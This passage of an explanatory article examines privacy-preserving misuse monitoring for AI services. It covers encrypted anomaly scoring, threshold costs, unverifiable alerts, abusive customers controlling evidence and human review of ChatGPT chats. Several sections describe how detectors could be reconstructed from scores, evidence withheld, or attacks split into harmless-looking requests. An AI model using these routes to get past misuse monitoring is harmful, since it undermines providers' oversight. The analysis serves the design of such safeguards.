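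OpenAI is testing similar hardware for the model itself. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them. This would close a gap in all these schemes, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it, even if the provider encrypts the record afterwards.

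### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the provider can compute a score without ever decrypting the record. The method handles addition and multiplication, and a subspace score requires nothing else. If M = I − PPᵀ, then M is symmetric and M² = M, so the residual score is:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ M (x − μ) = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ − 2 Σᵢ (Mμ)ᵢ xᵢ + μᵀMμ

This is a quadratic polynomial, since no term multiplies more than two measurements. The provider knows M and μ, and only x is encrypted. In the office example, the provider receives encrypted versions of 3 and −3, subtracts one from the other, squares the result and halves it, which gives an encrypted 18 that it cannot read. The provider can also combine several days easily by adding the encrypted measurements before squaring.

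The number of multiplications matters because each ciphertext contains a little random noise for security. Adding ciphertexts increases this noise slightly, while multiplying them increases it much more. After too many multiplications in a row, decryption fails unless the provider uses a slow procedure to refresh the ciphertext. The residual score needs only one round of multiplying encrypted numbers together. It equals ||x − μ||² − ||Pᵀ(x − μ)||², so with 768 measurements and ten normal directions, the provider squares only 778 encrypted numbers. The squared Mahalanobis distance is also quadratic. LatentBiopsy's angle is harder to compute on encrypted data because it requires a division and an inverse cosine.

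Comparing the score with a threshold is harder. The result must be 0 for every score below the threshold and 1 for every score above it. A polynomial can only approximate this jump, because a polynomial that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold is 18, and the provider tolerates unclear answers between 17 and 19. An approximation accurate to 1% outside that band would need a polynomial of degree around one hundred, compared with two for the score. A narrower band would need a higher degree. Other methods compare encrypted numbers bit by bit, which gives an exact answer but requires many more operations than computing the score.

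The provider could avoid the comparison by returning the encrypted score to the customer, who decrypts it and reports whether it exceeds the threshold. A dishonest customer can falsely report that it does not. Cryptographic proofs of correct decryption exist, but they require more computation. The scores also reveal information about the detector to the customer. A quadratic polynomial in 49 measurements has 1,275 coefficients, so a customer who could choose its inputs could work out the entire detector from 1,275 exact scores. If the provider held the key instead, it could decrypt the records as well as the score. Kurt and colleagues gave the key to a separate machine, which protects the records only as long as its operator doesn't collude with the provider.

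Neural networks also have to convert a conversation into a list of numbers before anyone can score it. These networks are much more complicated than a quadratic polynomial, so running one on encrypted text would be very slow. The provider could compute the numbers while its model answers the prompt, encrypt them with the customer's key and delete the originals. The customer could not then falsify the measurements, but it would have to trust the provider to delete the text. For now, encrypted scoring seems better suited to simple measurements, such as counts of requests, than to the meaning of conversations.

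### Alerts that the provider cannot check

All three methods can hide the content from the provider's staff, which makes it hard for them to tell true alerts from false ones. If abuse is rare, most alerts will be false even with a good detector, and many may have the same category and severity. Suspending every flagged account would mostly cut off innocent organisations, but doing nothing would let the abuse continue. Someone able to read the records might settle most of these cases quickly.

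The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about false positives apart from the right to appeal. But to appeal, a customer has to disclose its records. An organisation that has lost access to a service it depends on may feel it has to share them, though they may concern patients or clients who were never asked. Other organisations may not be allowed to share theirs. Anthropic says that many of its customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. The customers with the strongest reasons for demanding zero data retention may therefore find it hardest to show that they did nothing wrong.

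The detector is also harder to improve. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. When only the customer reviews a flag, the provider learns the result only if the customer reports it. Customers have good reason to report false alarms that threaten their access, but little reason to report correct ones. A provider that adjusted its detector based on these reports would tend to make it too lenient.

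### When the customer is the abuser

These schemes work best when the abuser is someone other than the customer. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, the bank wants to catch the thief, and its security staff understand the bank's normal work better than a provider's reviewer would. EFS sends them the alert and leaves the evidence with them. Like PASTRAL, it gives the bank's employees little privacy from their employer.

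If the customer is planning an attack, it receives the warning and controls the evidence. It can ignore the alert, or share a harmless selection of records in an appeal. It could also delete the rest, although OpenAI's index might then reveal that records were missing. A provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of every record so that any alteration would be detectable, but this would not force the customer to hand anything over. An abusive customer should not be left to investigate itself, yet Gogia observes that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

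The provider can still suspend a customer who refuses to explain repeated alerts, and both companies' software still checks individual requests. An abusive customer therefore gains the most from attacks in which each request looks harmless on its own, which are the attacks these schemes are meant to catch. Anthropic's original thirty-day rule works better in this case because an approved reviewer can read the flagged records without the customer's help. However, it requires innocent customers to trust Anthropic with all of their records.

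The provider and an outside investigator could each hold part of the decryption key, so that together they could open a flagged record without the customer's consent. This arrangement, which neither announcement proposes, would protect evidence from an abusive customer, but customers would no longer fully control who reads their records.

### People who read ChatGPT conversations

None of these protections covers OpenAI's consumer plans. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations under a programme called Project Lily. The programme is meant to improve answers, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says it is separate from manual safety checks. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what a user wanted and rate several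 possible answers from 1 to 7, looking for faults such as flattery and too many emojis.

The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter first removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. But the contractors receive a summary of the user's past conversations, which can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information", especially in short conversations. The setting that allows this review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for Enterprise, Business and educational accounts.
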